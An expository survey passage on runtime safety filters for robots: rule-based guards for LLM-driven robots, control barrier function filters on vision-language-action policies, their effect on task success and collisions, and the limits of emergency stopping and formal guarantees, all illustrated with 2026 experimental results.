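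All three kinds of error either occurred in the tests or are limitations the researchers acknowledge. Wang and colleagues had o1, an older OpenAI model, write rules for AgentSpec. One rule banned pouring altogether, which is an error in the rule itself. Another was meant to prevent the robot from misplacing a lit candle but did not check whether the robot was holding one, which is an error in translation. RoboGuard's researchers warn that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures. In their tests, the guard wrote no rule about people until the robot had found a person, so if someone is missing from the map, the rule may be missing too.

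CORE, presented by Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), separates identifying a danger from locating and avoiding it. A vision-language model first names the danger, for example the area around a wet-floor sign. A second program marks that area in the camera image and on a map, and a motion filter keeps the robot out. The calculated probability of staying safe accounts for failed detections. The method assumes that the robot recognises a dangerous area before entering it, which may not hold if a child runs towards the robot.

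A guard can also fail by being so cautious that the robot does not complete its task. In Zhu and colleagues' physical tests, four of the models never safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed over a small knife, with or without the guard. A robot that refused to serve tea whenever a child was at home would avoid burning the child, but it would not be very useful. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) presents a method that tries to keep the legitimate part of an unsafe instruction and abandons the task only if no safe goal remains. The tea robot could leave the cup in the kitchen and tell the person that the tea is ready.

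### What explicit beliefs and goals would change

A BDI agent in the same home might have the beliefs `hot(tea)` and `near(child, sofa)` and the goal `!serve(tea)`. A shield could use these directly instead of inferring from `move(mug2, sofa)` what the robot is carrying and why. A BDI agent's beliefs also determine which plan it chooses, whereas a language model can write an explanation next to its plan, but nothing guarantees that its next call follows from that explanation.

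Retrying is also easier in a BDI agent because the shield can exclude the failed plan by name. A language model may generate the same movement again in different words, so the guard would have to compare the translated events to detect the repetition.

However, explicit beliefs can be wrong or incomplete. The Safe-ROS agent's belief `stopped` could be false, and a child behind an armchair would be missing from a BDI agent's beliefs too. A BDI agent also has no plan for an instruction that its programmer did not foresee. Qin and colleagues' declared skills are a compromise, because the model can combine them freely while the guard checks each one against conditions that a developer wrote in advance.

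## Safety filters on learned robot policies: what intervention costs the task

A guard on a BDI plan or a language model's tool calls checks named steps, such as `go(wp2)` or `move(mug2, sofa)`. Many robot arms now run on learned policies, which are programs that map what the robot observes to its next movement, without named steps. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the sponge into the basket" and outputs small hand movements many times a second. The model learns these movements by imitating demonstrations, but imitation alone does not stop the arm from knocking over a glass on the way.

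A safety filter can correct these movements without changing the policy, but the correction also takes the robot away from the movement the policy learned for the task.

### A limit on how fast the robot may approach

Most of these filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) that turns the robot's state *x* into one number. The states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 form the safe set. For collisions, *h* is usually the distance to the obstacle minus a margin. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit gets stricter as *h* shrinks. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write it as

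d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. At *h* = 0, the filter therefore permits no further fall, and a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. Among the commands that respect the limit, the filter selects the one closest to the policy's command. If that command already respects the limit, it passes unchanged.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that works in steps. The robot's tool must stay at least 5 cm from a neighbouring switch, so *h* is the distance minus 5 cm, and *h* may fall by at most 35 per cent per step. Suppose the tool starts 10 cm away and every command moves it 1 cm closer.

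| Step | Distance | *h* | Permitted approach | Movement after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 5 cm | 1.75 cm | 1 cm, unchanged |
| 2 | 9 cm | 4 cm | 1.40 cm | 1 cm, unchanged |
| 3 | 8 cm | 3 cm | 1.05 cm | 1 cm, unchanged |
| 4 | 7 cm | 2 cm | 0.70 cm | 0.70 cm |
| 5 | 6.30 cm | 1.30 cm | 0.46 cm | 0.46 cm |
| 6 | 5.85 cm | 0.85 cm | 0.30 cm | 0.30 cm |

At least 65 per cent of *h* remains after each step, so the tool keeps getting closer to the 5 cm line without crossing it. At 50 steps a second, it slows from 50 to 15 cm per second by the sixth step. A command to move away would pass unchanged at any distance.

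Two settings determine the enforcement strength: the margin *m* and the share *γ* of *h* that one step may use up. The filter starts to correct a command of *s* centimetres per step when

distance < *m* + *s*/*γ*.

With a margin of 5 cm and commands of 1 cm, this happens at 7.9 cm if *γ* is 0.35 and at 15 cm if *γ* is 0.1. A smaller *γ* makes the robot brake more gently but also slows it where it is in no danger.

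### What a success rate leaves out

A robot can complete its task and still knock something over, so experiments on safety filters need several measures:

- Task success is the share of runs in which the robot completes the task, with or without a collision.
- The collision rate is the share of runs with a collision.
- Safe success is the share of runs in which the robot completes the task without a collision.
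- The intervention rate is the share of control steps in which the filter changes the command.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports the first three for a simulated robot arm with an object in its way. The object stood still, circled, moved back and forth, or moved off by one of three distances. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and the object with another, and keeps the arm's ellipsoids apart from the object's. A camera tracks the object's position. Each of the six conditions had 624 runs with the filter and 624 without, all using the vision-language-action model π0.5.

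On average, collisions fell from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent and safe success rose from 29.35 to 50.43 per cent. Task success changed from 62.93 to 61.38 per cent. This difference is not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a change of more than three percentage points either. The published rates also determine how the runs divide into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Without filter | With filter |
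|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |
| Task completed, collision | 33.58% | 10.95% |
| Task not completed, no collision | 5.03% | 22.30% |
| Task not completed, collision | 32.04% | 16.32% |

Task success barely changed with the filter, but the mix of outcomes changed a great deal. More than half of the successful runs without the filter included a collision, compared with fewer than a fifth with it. But runs in which the arm failed the task without hitting anything became more than four times as common. The policy cannot account for the filter's corrections until it plans its next batch of ten movements, and Agarwal suggests this delay can limit its recovery.

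The size of the benefit also depends on what counts as a collision. Agarwal counts a collision in any run where the object moves more than 1 mm from where it should be, even if the simulator records no contact with the robot. If only recorded contacts count, the collision rate falls from 53.85 to 13.17 per cent.

A small physical robot arm touched the object in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. It completed 13 tasks without the filter and 11 with it, but there were too few runs to show whether the filter reduced task success.

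### Margins and fallbacks in battery recycling

A metal object can short-circuit a charged battery cell by bridging its two terminals. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates an arm carrying an object past such a pair and counts a hazard if the object comes within 20 mm of both terminals at any point in the run. With the terminals at bench height, the object passed over them and never came that close, so a filter had nothing to prevent. The researchers therefore raised the terminals into the arm's path, and 26.9 per cent of unfiltered runs then produced a hazard.

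They first compared a rule that rejects any movement bringing the object too close to both terminals with a rule that rejects any movement bringing it too close to either one.

| Rule | Margin | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not close to both | 5 mm | 31.2% |
| Not close to either | 5 mm | 8.0% |
| Not close to both | 20 mm | 1.6% |
| Not close to either | 10 mm | 1.6% |

With a suitable margin for each, the two rules prevent hazards equally well, and task success is nearly the same, at 42.7 and 44.3 per cent. The second rule looks far better at 5 mm, but an object that approaches both terminals normally gets close to one of them first, so a wide enough margin around each terminal catches the same runs.

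The fallback made a much larger difference. These results are for the first rule with a 20 mm margin, with 192 runs per row:

| Fallback | Task success | Runs with a hazard | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First safe command from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

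Holding still reduced the number of successful runs by two thirds and left no less hazard than retreating. An arm that holds still beside the terminals gives the policy almost the same camera image again, so the policy is likely to repeat the movement that the filter has just rejected. Retreating moves the object away from the terminals, and the policy can continue from a new position. The intervention rates are consistent with this explanation, since the filter intervened only a tenth as often when the arm retreated.

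The smallest correction preserves as much of the policy's movement as possible, so the object stays near the edge of the forbidden region. The last fallback has the same problem because its list starts with the commands closest to the policy's own. Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each correction use more of the remaining clearance. When they did this with a rule that combines the other two, hazards rose from 10.9 to 17.7 per cent.

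Part of the effect comes from the margins. The either-terminal rule has a margin of 10 mm, but the hazard threshold is 20 mm, so an object 12 mm from both terminals obeys the rule and still counts as a hazard. Retreating usually takes the object well beyond the margin, but the smallest correction does not. Cao and colleagues compared the fallbacks at margins where retreating already worked well, so the smallest correction might do better with a wider margin.

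The best margin also depends on the object. With the same 10 mm margin on a second policy, which carried a bowl, retreating reduced hazards from 9.4 to 6.2 per cent, but the other three fallbacks did not reduce them.

### Situations that the demonstrations never showed

Corrections can also cause a task to fail long after the robot has passed the obstacle. Suppose the arm moves a sponge straight to a basket in every demonstration, and a filter now pushes the arm left to avoid a box. The policy then receives camera images from a position that no demonstration covered, so its next movements are unreliable. The filter has no information about how to reach the basket.

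Huang and colleagues tested this on a physical Franka arm with two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. All policies learned from the same 50 direct demonstrations plus 150 more, which differed between the versions. The results for π0.5, with 20 runs per figure, were:

| The other 150 demonstrations | Filter | Sponge: task success | Sponge: safe success | Drawer: task success | Drawer: safe success |
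|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | no | 30% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Direct paths | yes | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Curved and offset paths, no obstacle | yes | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | yes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

With direct demonstrations, the filter prevented every collision, but only one run in 20 succeeded. Results improved with more varied demonstrations because the policy had learned to complete the task from positions to the left and right of the direct path, so it could continue after a correction. The number of demonstrations was the same, so the improvement came from their variety. A second model, GR00T N1.5, did better than the first with direct demonstrations, reaching 40 per cent safe success on both tasks, and also improved with varied ones.

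The curved paths are especially useful because the people who recorded them did not need to know where an obstacle would be. These paths helped even with obstacles of a new size, type or location. Huang and colleagues also prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to the situations the robot encounters under the filter, provided the extra demonstrations are closer to those situations than the direct ones are. This does not guarantee that the policy will complete the task, because the proof concerns only which situations the data cover.

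Varied training did not make the filter unnecessary. In the sponge task without the filter, the policy trained on curved paths avoided the obstacle in 80 per cent of runs, but in only 50 per cent when the obstacles were unfamiliar. The policy trained to go around obstacles did worse, at 65 and 35 per cent.

### Learning from a correction

A policy can also learn with the filter switched on. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated three robots carrying one load through gates, corridors and a maze. The policies learned by trial and error while one filter corrected all three robots together.

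| Policy | Task success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Runs with a dropped load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| With filter, ordinary training | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| With filter, SAGE training | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter already ran during the ordinary training, but the policy learned little from it. In the electrical-switch example, the filter permits an approach of 0.70 cm when *h* is 2 cm. If the policy proposes 1.0 cm or 0.9 cm, the filter reduces both to 0.70 cm, so the robot moves the same way and earns the same reward. The policy therefore gets no signal that 0.9 cm was closer to a safe proposal.

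SAGE adds a softer version of the filter to the training calculation. For a proposal *a*, a permitted approach *L* and a penalty *κ*, it gives

(*a* + *κL*) / (1 + *κ*).

With *κ* = 4, the two proposals become 0.76 and 0.74 cm. The results now differ, so training can change the proposal itself. The robots still execute only movements passed through the strict filter. A second part of SAGE brings the robots' separate learning updates closer to an update for the whole team. With the filter on, the soft version alone raised success to 67.7 per cent, and the team update alone raised it to 66.9 per cent.

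SAGE's lead over the unfiltered policy is small compared with the variation between evaluations (a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points without the filter and 2.7 with SAGE). Its lead over ordinary training with the filter is clearer.

The success and collision results do not fully account for dropped loads. A correction to one robot also moves the load in the other robots' hands, which may be why drops more than doubled under the ordinary filter. With SAGE, drops were still more frequent than without any filter. The extra drops may be acceptable for so few collisions if the robots are carrying a table, but not if they are carrying a container of acid.

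The two experiments' figures are also not comparable, because one counts collision steps while Agarwal's collision rate is based on runs with a collision. One long scrape along a wall counts as many collision steps but only one such run.

Li and colleagues also had two humanoid robots and a person carry boards through confined passages. The trials show that the system can run on real robots, but they included no comparison without the filter.

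### Intervention rates and outdated maps

Liu and colleagues tested their filter on a humanoid robot. A human operator, instead of a learned policy, controlled the robot's arms through a virtual-reality headset. Two unpowered safety switches hung side by side on a wall. In each of 12 rounds, the operator tried to flip one switch with a tool on the robot's wrist and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other. The robot flipped the correct switch in 10 rounds and never flipped the wrong one. In the two failed rounds, the operator had chosen a switch that was hard to reach from where the robot stood.

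The filter changed 8.45 per cent of commands at the first standing position and 26.78 per cent at the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that much of the difference comes from the distance between the tool's resting pose and the forbidden switch, which was 28 cm at the first position and 12 cm at the second. The operator completed five of six rounds at each position, so a high intervention rate can simply mean that the robot works in a tight space. In the battery experiment, the smallest correction intervened slightly less often than retreating but left almost nine times as many runs with a hazard, so a low rate does not prove that the robot is safe.

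If the operator keeps pushing towards the wrong switch at the 5 cm line, the arm returns to its resting pose and waits for permission to continue. This requires the resting pose to be safe. At one robot position the researchers tried, the resting pose was only 4.92 cm from the wrong switch, so the arm had nowhere safe to retreat to. They moved the robot back, which put the left switch out of reach.

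The robot mapped the switches with its head camera once at each position and did not update the map while the operator worked. In a related button-pressing simulation, Liu and colleagues moved the panel without updating the map. The robot still pressed the button after the panel shifted 3 cm sideways. After the panel rotated 5 degrees, the robot missed the button but touched nothing it was supposed to avoid.

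These two runs with an old map do not show that such errors are harmless. If a real switch were 6 cm closer to the tool than on the map, the tool could hit it while the filter still calculated a distance of 6 cm.

### Is stopping always safe?

There is a good argument for stopping a robot whenever anything is in doubt, but it assumes that the robot stays upright without power, that braking harms nobody, and that the robot stops in a safe place. These assumptions usually hold for an arm that is bolted to the floor and carries nothing. The argument is that a stationary robot cannot drive into anyone, that engineers can check a stop without predicting the rest of the task, and that a switch that cuts the power can work even if the software has crashed. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the emergency stop the de facto standard for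 robot safety.

The first assumption is false for a humanoid, which needs its motors to balance. Cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. Sun and colleagues instead use a separate controller that brings the robot into a stable standing pose. This can also fail, for example if the robot is mid-step. They therefore define the value of a state as the probability that the controller reaches the pose in time without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limit. A neural network learns to estimate this probability from simulated stops and triggers the controller when the estimate drops below a threshold.

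Suppose the threshold is 0.95. If the probability falls gradually from 0.97 to 0.94, the stop will probably still succeed. If someone pushes the robot and the probability suddenly drops to 0.4, the stop begins too late. A higher threshold leaves more margin for sudden drops but causes more unnecessary stops.

A spilled drink shows that braking itself can cause harm. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, model the liquid in an open container as a pendulum and calculate the fastest stop that keeps its surface from tilting too far. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, report the figures for one of their tests with a robot arm:

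| Stop | Time | Tilt of the water | Rise in a cup 8 cm wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model of the liquid | 0.73 s | 22.3°, spilled | 1.6 cm |
| With a model of the liquid | 0.87 s | 5.3° | 0.4 cm |

The last column follows from the pendulum model, in which the liquid rises at the wall by the cup's radius times the tangent of the tilt. A cup filled to 1 cm below the rim would overflow only with the faster stop.

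With constant braking from half a metre per second, the gentler stop takes 0.14 seconds longer and adds 3.5 cm to the stopping distance, so the guard has to react that much farther from a person. If it reacts later, the robot may either hit the person or spill hot coffee on them. Hynninen and Kyrki's calculation limits the tilt, speed and acceleration but does not include the person's position.

The battery experiment tests the assumption about where the robot stops. Holding still beside the terminals was much safer than having no filter, but it was not safer than retreating and made most tasks fail. Standing still can be worse if the hazard moves, because an object approaching at 5 cm per second, the speed in Agarwal's simulations, crosses a 5 cm margin in one second and hits an arm that does not move away.

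A stop can also be hard to end. In one round of the switch experiment, the filter could no longer calculate a safe movement and held the arm still. Since the arm did not move, the calculation kept failing in the same way. The hold lasted 61 seconds, until the operator ordered the arm back to its resting pose. The switches were unpowered, so the only harm was lost time.

Tsai and colleagues argue that robots should aim for "safe non-completion", in which the task fails but nobody gets hurt. For a robot carrying a cup of hot coffee, this includes setting the cup down, because a robot that just stops is still holding it. The usual measures do not show whether a robot achieved this. In Agarwal's results, 22.30 per cent of runs had neither a collision nor a completed task, but these could include both arms that ended in a safe pose and arms stuck just above a glass.

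### Why collisions remain despite a formal guarantee

Agarwal's arm still collided in more than a quarter of runs, even though the control barrier function comes with a proof that the robot stays in the safe set. The proof holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, the hazard does not move, measurements are exact, the arm moves as the model predicts, correction is continuous, and at least one command respects the limit at every moment. Agarwal lists these conditions and reports the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

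The runs in which the object moved 30 cm away show how much depends on the measurements:

| Information available to the filter | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Object's position at the start only | 30.29% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.44% |
| Exact shape and movement | 18.43% |

Better tracking could prevent some of the remaining collisions, but most have other causes, since the arm still collided in 18.43 per cent of runs with exact information. The filter does not cover the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximates how the other parts move. If no command respects the limit, it executes the policy's original command, which leaves the arm unprotected at that step. Liu and colleagues' filter holds the arm still in that case, which is usually better but does not protect it from an approaching object.

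Errors that shift all of the filter's distance estimates in the same direction are especially dangerous. Cao and colleagues gave their filter wrong values for the positions of the terminals or the size of the carried object. With the either-terminal rule, typical size errors of 10 mm raised hazards from 1.6 to 12.0 per cent, while position errors twice as large raised them only to 9.4 per cent. If the filter underestimates the object's size, it overestimates the distance to both terminals.

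Li and colleagues' guarantee applies only to a model that predicts the next step, which they say explains the remaining collisions. Liu and colleagues measured the difference between commanded and actual motion. Their commands never took the tool closer than 50 mm to the wrong switch, but the real arm lagged behind its commands and came within 49.04 mm, an error well within the margin.

A moving hazard is harder to handle. Suppose a tool has an *h* of 0.2 cm and an object approaches it by 0.1 cm per step. A filter that treats the object as stationary permits the tool to move 0.07 cm towards it, and the two movements together reduce *h* to 0.03 cm. After the next step, *h* is negative, although the filter has approved every command. Agarwal suggests including the hazard's speed in the limit. The permitted approach would then be 0.07 − 0.1 = −0.03 cm, so the tool would have to retreat by at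 least 0.03 cm. If a wall behind the arm prevents this, no command satisfies the limit, and the proof no longer applies.
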